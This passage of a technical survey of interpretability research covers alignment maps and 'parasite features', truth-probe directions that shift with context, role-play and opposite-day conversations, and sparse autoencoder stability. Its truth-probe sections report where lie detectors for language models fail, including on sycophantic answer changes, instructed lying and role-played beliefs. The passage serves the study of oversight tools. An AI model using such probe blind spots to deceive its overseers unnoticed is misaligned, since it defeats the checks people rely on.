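A map that exists in theory could still be impossible to find in practice, so Sutter and colleagues trained three types of alignment map. One used the neurons as they are, one was linear (a rotation or reflection), and one was a reversible neural network that could transform the activations nonlinearly.

On the task of comparing pairs, the linear map found L and R in the early layers of a small trained network but did much worse in the third layer. The non-linear map was almost perfectly accurate in every layer, so the apparent difference in where the network stores its variables depended on the choice of map. The most complex map also exceeded 80% accuracy on a network with random weights, on a task with only two possible answers.

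They then tested indirect object identification, in which a language model has to complete a sentence such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is named first or second. Non-linear maps reached 100% accuracy on randomly initialised Pythia models of every size, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, but these models do not, so the maps must have learned to solve it themselves.

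The results over the course of training are more encouraging. The largest model began to learn the task at around step 3,000. An eight-layer map was almost perfect from the start, but maps with one or two layers became perfect only later in training. Linear maps came close only in the fully trained model, and their performance roughly followed the model's own. Training therefore changes how simple a map can be and still work, and causal abstraction can measure this change.

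The theorem implies that a perfect map exists for a third algorithm for comparing pairs, which first copies one of the symbols, but accuracy stayed near 50% with all types of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their non-linear map was too small.

Researchers who allow only linear maps will miss variables that a network encodes non-linearly, but if they allow every map, they will find any variable in any network. They have no principled rule for choosing a level of complexity in between. This problem has been called the non-linear representation dilemma.

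### Allowing only linear maps

The most common response is to allow only linear maps. Later layers apply matrices to the activations, so they can plausibly read any variable easily if a linear map can isolate it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), for example, defines a network's representations through linear maps of limited size. In 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model that non-linearly encoded a variable with a causal role, although small networks trained to repeat sequences do.

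However, a non-linear version of distributed alignment search outperformed the linear original in a competition to locate variables in language models. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) cautions that more validation is needed to confirm that the models use what the method found. Without it, the higher score could come from a better description of the models or from a map that computes more of the variables itself.

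Linear maps can also find variables that a network doesn't have. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) begins with a thought experiment about a language model that chooses "is" or "are" according to whether the subject is singular or plural. An added neuron records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect any output. An alignment map can still make it seem as if gender determined the verb.

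Let g be the gender neuron, with −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and let n be a direction that makes the model write "are" when positive and "is" when negative. Both subjects are singular, so "man" is (−1, −1) and "woman" is (1, −1). Now use the invertible linear map

(g, n) → (g, n − 2g)

This sends "man" to (−1, 1) and "woman" to (1, −3). Copying the first coordinate from "woman" into "man" gives (1, 1), which is g = 1 and n = 3 in the original coordinates, so the model outputs "are". The reverse swap gives n = −5, so the model outputs "is". Someone who saw only these swaps would conclude that the model uses plural verbs for women.

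Sutter, Yao and colleagues call such a result a parasite feature. It combines a direction that separates the inputs with an unrelated direction that steers the output, and the alignment map links the two. They prove that an invertible linear map of this kind exists whenever the inputs form tight enough clusters along the first direction and the second direction reliably steers the output. The two directions may even be perpendicular. Rotations can also produce parasite features, but only under stricter conditions.

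### A false "carry the one"

Sutter, Yao and colleagues found a counterpart to the thought experiment in a real model, Pythia-1b. Their map made the subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural. It was only slightly more flexible than a rotation, since it rotated the activation and then applied a two-by-two matrix to two of the coordinates. Rotations alone had a weaker effect.

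No researcher would believe that English verbs agree with gender, so this parasite is harmless. The second case is more serious because the variable is plausible. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens. A benchmark for interpretability methods included the hypothesis that Llama 3.1 8B does the same. Researchers could not find the carry variable with rotations, but they seemed to find it with the more flexible map. When they used that map to copy "no carry" from the sum of 18 and 11 into the sum of 27 and 64, the model answered 81 instead of 91, as the algorithm predicts.

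Several checks suggest that this variable is a parasite too. Sutter, Yao and colleagues moved activations within the plane the map had found and recorded how the answers changed. Sums with a carry differed from sums without one in their position along one diagonal, but moving activations along the other diagonal raised or lowered the answer by ten. In a comparison case, where the subject's grammatical number does control the verb, each group of inputs already lay in the region that produces that group's output.

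Removing the whole plane from the activations lowered accuracy on two-digit sums only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random planes had no effect on average. This is strong evidence that the plane is unnecessary, but not proof, because language models can compensate for missing parts. The model may still represent the carry in some non-linear way, but the experiment shows that we can't infer a carry variable from the accuracy of the swaps alone.

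Researchers argued over such cases before parasite features had a name. Makelov and colleagues described "interpretability illusions", in which an intervention combines a direction that the rest of the network ignores with one that is normally inactive. Wu and colleagues replied that using an ignored direction isn't necessarily a mistake. That defense is harder to make for parasite features, because both directions can be active and used for unrelated purposes.

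Swaps can also create activations the network would never compute itself, and *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) measures how far these activations depart from natural ones. Such measurements would not catch every spurious mapping, since a swap can produce an activation that is normal for some other input.

More expressive maps therefore find more of the variables that exist, but they also leave more competing descriptions standing:

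| Permitted maps | What they can miss | What they can wrongly find |
|---|---|---|
| None (single neurons) | Variables spread over several neurons | Fewest false matches |
| Rotations | Variables that need stretching or bending | Parasite features, under strict conditions |
| Invertible linear maps | Non-linear variables | Parasite features, under looser conditions |
| Any invertible function | Nothing | Any algorithm for the task |

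### Demanding success on new inputs

The lookup table in the proof covers only inputs that its designer already knows. Sutter and colleagues call it extreme overfitting and tested for overfitting using the names in the indirect object identification task. The non-linear map failed when the training and test sentences used different names. It had succeeded on unseen sentences in their main experiments, so a test set that resembles the training set is too easy.

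Geiger and colleagues hold that generalisation mainly separates a good explanation from a trivial one. They accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm that some map can match to it, since the map allows perfect control over the algorithm's variables. But researchers usually want to know what a network will do in cases they haven't examined. If a child compares pairs of shapes and faces using L and R, the child should also be able to compare pairs of arrows. If the child can't, the variable we called "same" meant at most "same shape or same expression".

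Geiger and colleagues cite a finding by Huang and colleagues that variables located with linear maps help predict how language models behave on changed versions of a task, such as comparing prices in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars. A lookup table could not predict behavior on these changed tasks.

Even linear maps often fail to generalise. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports a search for the carry in problems with four-digit numbers, using a version of distributed alignment search that also learns how many coordinates to swap. On 64 new pairs of problems, the swap produced the exact predicted answer 1.6% of the time for one version of the model and 12.5% for another. Accuracy was about as low on the pairs used for tuning (3.1% and 9.4%), so the method never found a reliable variable. Negative results like this are useful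 because they show that a mapping can fail the test.

Generalisation doesn't remove parasite features, however. The map in the gender example would still work on new sentences about men and women as long as both directions kept their roles. Its success would reflect two real regularities in the network, but not the connection between them.

### Charging for complexity

Another option is to penalise complex maps. Voita and Titov proposed this for probes in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020). They measure how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations, rather than the probe's accuracy. This total reflects both the probe's errors and the effort of specifying or training it. A probe that memorises random tags needs a long description, so it scores badly even if it is accurate.

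A similar score for alignment maps would favour the trained Pythia model over the untrained one, which needs a more complex map. But the score depends on how the map is described, and researchers haven't agreed on how to weigh complexity against accuracy. Penalising complexity would also do little to rule out the false carry, which needed only a two-by-two matrix in addition to an ordinary rotation.

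### When a match is informative

A match is informative to the extent that it could have failed. If a method finds "carry the one" as easily in an untrained network as in one that can add, its success is not evidence of how the trained network adds. Neither is the success of a map chosen only after simpler ones failed, unless further checks support it.

A network and an algorithm can also agree under all corresponding interventions without this telling us which part of the network represents which variable, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out. In an example from Geiger and colleagues that uses the two pairs, a circuit could compute L and the final answer directly from the four inputs, and never compute R. We can still recover R from L and the answer, because the second pair matches exactly when L agrees with the answer. A translation of the circuit then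 has all the variables of the original algorithm. But setting L alone in that translation requires rewiring the circuit, since R would otherwise change too.

Control tasks use random tags to measure how much a probe can memorise. Alignment maps can be tested in a similar way, by training them on deliberately false variables to see how well the maps can fit them. Sutter, Yao and colleagues did this for addition. Using the direction that separates sums with a carry from sums without one, they trained maps that changed the answer by amounts other than ten. A real carry adds exactly ten, so a map that can make it add another amount does not describe how the model does addition.

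## Does a concept keep the same direction in every context?

A direction that separates true statements from false ones in one dataset may fail when the topic, wording or conversation changes. A global mapping needs directions that work in every context, or at least a rule for how they change. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly with factual truth, because true and false statements are easy to write and check, and because a reliable truth direction could reveal when a language model produces a statement that it internally represents as false.

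### Truth probes that transfer

Researchers usually score a truth probe by its AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a probe that ranks every false statement above every true one scores 0.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on simple statements about six topics, such as cities, inventors and chemical symbols. On Llama 3.1 8B, these probes also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or", on exam and trivia questions with an answer attached, and on answers that depended on a passage in the prompt. The benefit for trivia was modest. About 55% of the model's sampled answers were correct, compared with 64% of those the probe accepted.

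The probes scored 1 on the trained model but 0.50 to 0.58 on a copy with random weights, so they did not simply learn the task themselves, which is the worry behind control tasks.

Transfer from plain to negated statements depended on the model. It failed on all six topics in Llama 2 7B but worked on four in Llama 3.1 8B and all six in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B. Bao and colleagues used a low threshold for success, counting any score above 0.5, but the trend suggests that stronger models represent truth more uniformly.

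*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) compared five kinds of truth in Llama 3.3 70B: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one of them worked well on the others. So a direction that separates true from false definitions of a triangle can also help classify the statement that Frodo carried the ring to Mordor as true or false.

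### Where the transfer fails

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Probes for statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" were almost perfect from layer 4 onwards. But between layers 4 and 10, they classified negated statements almost exactly backwards. They had probably learned to detect whether a city and a country belong together. Paris and Australia don't, so "The city of Paris is not in Australia" got a low score although it is true. In the middle layers, the probes classified both forms well.

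At layer 25, a probe trained on simple sums worked well on city statements, but transfer to harder counting and arithmetic tasks failed:

| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Sums with one operation | Plain, negated and joined city statements | 0.96 |
| Counting how many of two cities are in a country | The same with five cities | 0.57 |
| Sums with two operations | Sums with three operations | Below 0.65 |

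The counting result is the most informative because a probe trained on lists of five cities scored 0.82, which shows that the model's activations did separate true counts from false ones, but along a different direction. The model may not work out whether the longest sums are correct, since even a probe trained on them scored only 0.59 with one version of the prompt.

The direction also depends on the wording of the prompt. For simple statements about cities, a probe trained with the question "Is the following correct?" in front was almost perpendicular to one trained without it. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) found that models use relevant context when they place a sentence along a truth direction, but that irrelevant context also moves the sentence considerably.

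Ying and colleagues found two kinds of lying that their probes missed. In one, the model changed its answer to a science question after a user who claimed to have a PhD gave a different one. In the other, they prompted the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that true statements broke the user's expectations. Probes trained on the five kinds of truth scored about 0.55 on both. A probe trained on the second kind of lying scored about 0.28 on the others, well below chance.

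### One truth direction or a sum of several?

When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the datasets together, it did well on all of them. They conclude that both general and specific truth directions exist, and that a probe's failure to transfer doesn't prove there is no general one.

They also isolated both types. They first removed several directions that worked on every kind of truth. The first of these was 85% accurate on logic and up to 100% accurate on the other kinds. They then trained new probes on what remained, and each probe was accurate on its own kind of truth but close to chance on the others.

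However, a probe that works in every context may not have found a single concept. Suppose a network uses three perpendicular directions, d₁ for facts, d₂ for logic and d₃ for honest answers to a user. A probe along the sum d₁ + d₂ + d₃ would give correct readings in all three cases, even though the network has no single concept that matches the sum. Steering offers some support for this interpretation. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding most of the specific directions slightly strengthened the model's preference for correct answers to factual questions, while adding the general direction slightly weakened it. But the effects were small, and the test used only factual questions, which favours directions that come from facts.

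To predict which transfers would work, Ying and colleagues compared probes w and v by

wᵀΣv / √(wᵀΣw · vᵀΣv)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. This measure accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer scores, against 56% for the ordinary cosine. It is the correlation between the two probes' readings on the test data, so no change of coordinates affects it. That also makes its success less surprising. One of the two probes was trained on the test domain and is nearly perfect there, so any probe that agrees with it will do well.

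### Neuron 221

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) had found the same problem with single neurons. They looked at the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT, an early language model. For neuron 221, these looked like song titles in one dataset and like historical events with dates in another. Someone with only one of the datasets would have given the neuron a clear but wrong label. The neurons in the study showed 2.5 different patterns on average, and weighted combinations of neurons produced the same illusion.

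They traced it partly to the geometry of BERT's activation space and partly to the datasets, each of which covers only a narrow slice of English. They distinguish three types of concept direction:

- A global direction tracks the same concept on any text.
- A dataset-level direction tracks the concept throughout one dataset but not in others.
- A local direction tracks it only within a small region of activation space.

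By this standard, the direction from the early-layer probe for cities was dataset-level. The direction from the probes that transferred between five kinds of truth was closer to global, but it failed on sycophantic answers.

### Opposite day

These studies varied the dataset or the prompt. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to a direction during a single conversation.

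Lampinen and colleagues worked mainly with Google's Gemma 3 27B. A language model wrote yes/no questions, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", and then rewrote them so that the opposite answer was true. This made "yes" right as often as "no", so a probe could not succeed by detecting the word "yes". The researchers gave Gemma each question with both answers and recorded the activation at the answer. They then trained a linear probe, a logistic regression, on 90% of the questions. The probe's score, φ, is higher for answers it classes as factual.

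The margin summarises how well the probe separates the answers to a set of questions:

margin = Σ [φ(question, factual answer) − φ(question, non-factual answer)]

If the factual answer to a question scores 2 and the other scores −1, the question adds 3 to the margin. If the scores are swapped, it subtracts 3. A negative margin therefore means that the probe scores the factual answers lower overall than the others.

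The first test used a short scripted exchange in which the user announces that it is opposite day and the model gives two false answers, for example that the Earth is larger than the sun. After this exchange, the margin on new science questions was negative. A direction for ethical and unethical answers also reversed, and both reversals occurred again in Qwen3 14B, a model from another company.

Gemma was answering in reverse, since its own accuracy on general questions fell from 99% to 12%. So the probe may have learned which answer the model is supposed to give, which is normally the factual one. To rule this out, Lampinen and colleagues trained a stricter probe on both ordinary and opposite-day examples, all labelled according to the facts. It had to find a direction that stays the same whether or not the model is answering in reverse.

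### Answers that change sides

They then replayed two conversations that Gemma had not written. In one, a model discusses whether it is conscious. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and finally calls itself a god. The stricter probe continued to separate the answers to general questions. But on questions about the topic of the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?", the margin became negative. Gemma's own answers followed the same pattern:

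| Questions | Correct with an empty prompt | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 95% | 95% |
| The model's identity | 90% | 87% | 63% |
| Consciousness | 86% | 36% | Not tested |
| Chakras | 78% | Not tested | 0% |

"Correct" is debatable for consciousness, where the researchers counted denial as the factual answer, so the chakras conversation is the clearer case.

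The effect was similar when Gemma produced the conversation itself instead of replaying someone else's script. In a scripted argument between two models, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the margin shifted back and forth depending on which was speaking. After the chakras conversation, one exchange in which the model criticised its earlier replies moved the margin part of the way back.

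Fiction changed the margin far less than the conversations did. A science fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun barely changed the margin for questions about it, and a story about a model named Gemma that becomes conscious had a somewhat larger effect. The shifts also depended on model size, and were weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and small in the 4-billion-parameter one.

Lampinen and colleagues steered Gemma using a separate direction, found just before the answer, that predicts "yes". With an empty prompt, pushing activations along this direction made Gemma say "yes" more often. After the chakras conversation, the same push made "no" more likely for questions about chakras. In the consciousness conversation, the effect was roughly the same as with an empty prompt, so steering that works in one long conversation may not work in another.

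The study covers only a few conversations and does not identify the mechanism. Because the main probe reads activations after the answer has appeared, it can't show that those activations cause the answer.

### Did the concept move?

The chakra answers had changed position along the direction, but the direction had not reversed as a whole. At the same point in the chakras conversation, the same probe still ranked general facts correctly.

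Lampinen and colleagues favour the explanation that a model continuing a conversation is role-playing, and represents answers from the viewpoint of its character. This would account for both the swings in the argument and the weak effect of stories labelled as fiction.

Evidence from other models complicates this. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin. They measured truth scores for claims the figure would have believed but that are now known to be false, such as that the aether carries light waves, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. Fine-tuning the model on a character's answers made it speak convincingly as that character but raised the scores of these claims by only 0.05. A more thorough form of character training raised them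 by 0.12.

The largest change came from emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model malicious in general. False claims such as denials of historical atrocities rose by 0.28. The truth direction also rotated, with a cosine of about 0.58 between the probes for the normal and misaligned models. Retraining can therefore rotate a direction that playing a character may leave almost unchanged.

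It is unclear why role-play had so little effect here. Sturgeon and colleagues probed statements in the user's message, whereas Lampinen and colleagues probed the model's own answers. But Sturgeon and colleagues' results changed little when they scored statements in the model's turn instead. The models and prompts also differed, and a long conversation in which the assistant gradually adopts a belief may work differently from an instruction to play Darwin. Role-play did have some effect on the probes, since scores fell more for false claims the figure would have rejected than for those the figure would have believed.

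The probes may also never have measured truth. Bao and colleagues warn that theirs probably capture what people widely accept, which overlaps with the facts. Labelling Lampinen and colleagues' direction "accepted by the current speaker" would explain most of the results. A speaker on opposite day still accepts the facts but says the reverse, so a probe can learn to ignore the game. A speaker who preaches about chakras accepts the claims, and the probe correctly classifies them as accepted. On this reading, the direction is stable and only its label was wrong. A lie detector based on it would still fail, because it would pass any falsehood accepted by the character the model is playing.

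### Rotation from layer to layer

In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) told Llama 3.1 8B either to answer honestly or to lie about statements such as "Beijing is a city in Serbia". At each layer, they calculated a truth direction for each instruction by subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. The two directions were nearly parallel in the early layers. From about layer 9 they diverged, becoming perpendicular and then almost opposite.

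The same thing happened when the model had to agree with a user's mistaken opinion, when it had to say whether an object was to the left or right from another person's viewpoint, and when it played a salesperson who had a reason to lie but had not been told to. It did not happen when the model was wrong because it lacked the knowledge. The representations of true and false statements were then harder to separate and formed curves in the later layers.

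Yang and colleagues describe this as a rotation of the representation, but two fixed directions could produce the same measurements. Let t be a direction for "the statement is true" and a a perpendicular one for "the answer to give is 'True'", both of length 1, and let β be the strength of the answer relative to the fact. Under the honest instruction, the difference between true and false statements is t + βa. Under the instruction to lie, the answer is reversed and the difference is t − βa. The cosine between the two is

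(1 − β²) / (1 + β²)

In early layers, before the model has prepared an answer, β is 0 and the cosine is 1. When the answer is as strong as the fact, the cosine is 0, and when it is three times as strong, the cosine is −0.8. The direction t stays the same throughout, but the researcher's estimate of it rotates because it mixes the two concepts. A probe trained on both instructions could still find t.

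Copying activations from a few attention heads in a lying run into an honest run reproduced much of both the lying and the rotation. Yang and colleagues infer that the two have a common cause, but do not claim that the rotation itself produces the lie.

This pattern probably doesn't explain the chakras result, because there the answers were already reversed in the first layers where the probe worked, about a third of the way through Gemma, and mostly stayed reversed after that. Lampinen and colleagues found no early stage at which the model still represented the facts correctly.

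### What stays the same when context moves a concept

Even if context moves a concept, it may do so in an orderly way. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, measured these movements for about 1,000 words in language models from six families. They put each word w into a neutral prompt, "Thinking of the following concept", and into prompts that stress one aspect, such as its sensory properties or a typical situation. The displacement is the difference between the two activations:

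displacement(w, context) = activation(w, context) − activation(w, neutral prompt)

Hu and colleagues found that a context moves different words in different directions and by different amounts, so a mapping can't fully remove its effect by subtracting the same vector from every word. The main axis of variation accounts for only 7–15% of the variance in these displacements. The displacements still share a common part, since their figures imply that a typical one points about 38 to 50 degrees away from the average, whereas unrelated directions would be about 90 degrees apart.

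The individual part also follows patterns. Abstract words vary more than concrete ones in the direction they move, and words with many close neighbours in meaning move less. Both correlations are weak to moderate (0.2 to 0.4).

Hu and colleagues used one model to predict how words move in another. For a word such as "dog", they found which other words move like it in Qwen2.5 7B. They then predicted its displacement in Llama 3.1 8B as a weighted average of the other words' displacements in Llama, with the largest weights for the words most similar to "dog" in Qwen. These predictions were clearly better than those made with shuffled weights, which were no better than chance.

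Hu and colleagues conclude that concepts keep stable relations to one another even as context moves them. This is the most constructive reply to the evidence that directions change, but most of their comparisons are between different models in the same context. They provide less evidence that "dog" and "cat" are related in the same way in two different contexts within one model, which a global mapping for that model would need. Their prompts are also short and mild compared with a conversation that persuades a model it is a god.

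### A mapping with context as an input

A context-dependent mapping would be a function F(h, c), where h is the activation and c describes the context. In the simplest version, the direction d is fixed and only the threshold b varies with context, so the score is d·h − b(c). This would handle prompts that raise or lower all the scores together, as chat formatting does. But it could not turn a negative margin between two answers into a positive one, because the margin is the difference between their scores and the threshold cancels.

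c can correct a reversal only by changing the direction or its sign. Suppose the probe measures what the speaker accepts, and let c be 1 if the speaker accepts the facts about a topic and −1 if the speaker rejects them. Multiplying the probe's score by c then recovers the factual answer. In the chakras conversation, c would be −1 for questions about chakras and 1 for questions about sound in space, so one value of c for the whole conversation would not be enough.

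If every topic and conversation had its own c, the mapping would become another lookup table. To be informative, it would have to determine c by a rule and work in conversations not used to find that rule.

If the activation records c, the mapping can still be one function of h, though a more complicated one than a table of directions. Yang and colleagues offer some evidence that networks do record such information. Using three projections of the activation at each layer, a simple classifier could distinguish honest answers, successful lies and failed attempts to lie with 90% accuracy, or 77% when the instructions had new wording. But the classifier needed the activation's path through the layers, so a single vector at one layer may not contain enough information to determine how it should be interpreted.

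## Does dictionary learning recover one correct set of concepts?

A probe tests for a concept that a researcher has already chosen, such as truth. Mapping a whole network also requires a list of concepts to look for, which nobody can write in advance. Dictionary learning derives this list from the network's activations by finding a large set of vectors such that every activation is roughly the sum of a few of them. But different sets may fit the activations equally well.

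### How a sparse autoencoder works

Most researchers use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network with two parts. The encoder turns an activation h into a long list z of feature strengths. The decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up dictionary vectors in those proportions:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The columns of W_dec are the dictionary vectors, and the two b terms are constant offsets. The function σ, such as ReLU or TopK, sets most strengths to zero. TopK keeps only the k largest. For example, in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) rebuild activations of 768 numbers from a dictionary of 4,096 vectors, using only 40 at a time.

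Training minimises

loss = |h − ĥ|² + α × (sum of the strengths in z)

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises using many features or strong ones. Neither term measures whether the features match human concepts. TopK SAEs can omit the second term because k already limits how many features are used.

After dictionary learning has found the features, a language model labels each one by reading texts in which it is active and describing what they share. As Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, the description is then scored on how well it predicts where the feature is active in new texts.

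### The Golden Gate Bridge and other successes

The best-known feature represents the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton and colleagues (2024) found it in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet without having to train a probe for bridges first. Strengthening the feature made the model keep bringing up the bridge, as McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*.

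SAEs have had less famous successes too. In SAEs that Ghosh and colleagues trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B, a single feature detected a given concept with about 80% accuracy on average. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) mentions that researchers have used SAEs to debug deployed models and to find candidate biomarkers in a model of epigenetic data.

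Many features are readable, and changing some of them has sensible effects, but this doesn't show that the dictionary is the only good one. Another dictionary could also contain a vector for the bridge and divide everything else up differently. SAEs aren't always the best tool for steering either. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes a test of controlling which language a model writes in. Adding the difference between average activations scored 84.5, while the SAE version scored 42.3, although the two methods edited different layers.

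### Red circles and blue squares

Suppose each input to a network is a red or blue circle or square, and the network's activations have four coordinates, for red, blue, circle and square. A red circle gives the activations (1, 0, 1, 0) and a blue square gives (0, 1, 0, 1). One dictionary has a vector for each colour and each shape. Another has a vector for each combination, such as (0.71, 0, 0.71, 0) for red circles, which is (1, 0, 1, 0) scaled to length 1.

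| | Colours and shapes | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary vectors | Red, blue, circle, square | Red circle, red square, blue circle, blue square |
| Active features per item | 2 | 1 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of strengths | 2 | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly, but the sparsity penalty is lower for the dictionary of combinations. Most people would prefer the dictionary of colours and shapes, because adding one vector for green would then cover both green circles and green squares.

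The size of the dictionary also affects which concepts it recovers. Ten colours and ten shapes make 100 combinations. An SAE with 20 features has room for each colour and each shape, but it would need 100 to give every combination its own feature. Researchers choose the size, so they may get colours and shapes from one SAE and coloured shapes from another.

### When the data fix the concepts

Sparsity is only one source of ambiguity. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, treat concepts as hidden causes of the activations and ask when the activations determine them. In their simplest example, we observe only two activations, u and v, each half of the time. Here are two explanations:

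- Concept a is present three quarters of the time and concept b one quarter. Concept a produces u two thirds of the time and v one third, while b always produces v.
- Concepts c and d are each present half of the time. Concept c always produces u, and d always produces v.

In the first explanation, u occurs with probability 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2, so both explanations fit any amount of data equally well. But under the first, v is equally likely to have come from a or b, while under the second it certainly came from d. Some of the variation in the first explanation comes from noise in how concepts produce activations, whereas in the second all of it comes from the concepts themselves.

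Squires and Ravikumar prove a theorem about when such rival explanations are impossible. The theorem assumes that all permitted explanations share the same kind of noise, which rules out the pair above. Any two explanations of the same data are then related by a one-to-one relabelling of the concepts. A relabelling can turn one valid explanation into another only if it respects both the assumptions about how concepts are distributed, for example that only a few are present at once, and the assumptions about how concepts produce activations, for example that they add up linearly. If all such relabellings are harmless, such as changes of order, the concepts are identifiable.

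For dictionary learning, they use the theorem to rederive a classic result. The dictionary is identifiable up to the order and scale of its vectors under these conditions:

- Every activation is an exact weighted sum of dictionary vectors.
- At most s concepts are present at a time.
- Any 2s dictionary vectors are linearly independent. Otherwise two different sets of s concepts could produce the same activation.
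- Every set of s concepts occurs, and their strengths vary freely.

The coloured shapes don't meet the last condition, since red never occurs with blue and all strengths are fixed. If colours could be vivid or pale and shapes clear or blurred, a vivid red but blurred circle might have the activation (2, 0, 1, 0). This is not a multiple of any combination vector, so the data would start to support colours and shapes as the concepts.

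This supports the claim by Klindt and colleagues that sparse methods can recover concepts up to reordering, but it also shows that the claim depends on several assumptions. Ordinary SAEs do not enforce linear independence, and they leave some reconstruction error. Nobody knows whether the concepts in a language model occur in enough combinations.

### What stays the same across 96 runs

One test is to train an SAE twice on the same activations, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights. Paulo and Belrose found that the two SAEs can learn substantially different features. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, repeated the experiment on a larger scale, training 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on activations from layer 7 of GPT-2. They counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if its dictionary vector had a cosine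 similarity of at least 0.7 with any of that SAE's dictionary vectors.

On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the others, and 10% reappeared in at most 5% of them. The criterion is fairly loose, since a cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of about 45 degrees. Longer training helped at first, but about 8% of features remained unstable after 10 billion tokens.

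The type of SAE also made a large difference:

| SAE type | Average active features | Variance explained | Unstable features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 83% | 0.3% | 81% |
| JumpReLU, with a learned threshold for each feature | 58 | 88% | 3% | 62% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 10% | 52% |

Unstable features mostly responded to the surface of the text. Their automatic descriptions mentioned substrings 39% of the time and phrases 4% of the time, compared with 11% and 32% for stable features. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that switching off unstable features did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than switching off stable ones, even when they switched off four times as many unstable features to make up for how rarely those are active.

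The unstable features varied individually between runs, but together they spanned similar subspaces, so they were not random either. This can happen when several features lie in the same plane, as 20 of the 100 true features did in a 32-dimensional artificial dataset. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost every time, but features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. The SAEs tended to find the plane but learned different directions within it.

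The evidence for shared subspaces is weaker in GPT-2. The unstable features had an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole space, so their subspaces would overlap considerably even by chance. Gerasimov and colleagues accept that this mechanism may not explain every unstable feature. They also built new SAEs from the features that reappeared most often across runs. These SAEs explained almost as much variance as ordinary ones, so a set of repeatable features can be nearly complete by that measure.

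### More data and larger dictionaries

Ghosh and colleagues tested whether more data makes SAEs agree by comparing SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with one trained on 500 million. They counted a feature as a match only if its encoder and decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with those of the same feature in the larger run. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, the share of features that matched rose from 2% to 17% and then 29%. For a ReLU SAE, it rose from 28% to 41% and then 47%.

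With 5 million activations, reconstruction was already close to that of the largest run, so low error is weak evidence that the features are repeatable. Some of the weaker matches between runs were clearly wrong. For example, one feature in the small run responded to medical words, but its closest match in the large run responded to mathematical expressions and code.

More data should help only if there is a single best dictionary to find. Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs trained on more and more activations converge on the same features, but they assume that these features are identifiable and that training reaches the best solution. The largest run also produces only one SAE, so agreement with it doesn't show that a feature is correct.

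Leask and colleagues argued that SAE features vary with dictionary size and so are not canonical units, meaning units that every good decomposition would contain. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary uses several features to represent a concept that a smaller one represents with a single feature. A "bird" feature might become "songbird", "seabird" and "bird of prey".

Feature absorption is harder to notice. Suppose (1, 0) stands for "bird" and (0, 1) for what distinguishes penguins from other birds, so penguins have the activation (1, 1). The sparsity penalty is 2 when both features represent a penguin, but 1.41 when a single penguin feature does. Training may therefore put the information about birds into the penguin feature and leave the "bird" feature off for penguins. A researcher who used "bird" to find texts about birds would then miss those about penguins. Lamsiyah and colleagues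 point out that information can be present even when its feature is inactive.

### What an SAE leaves out

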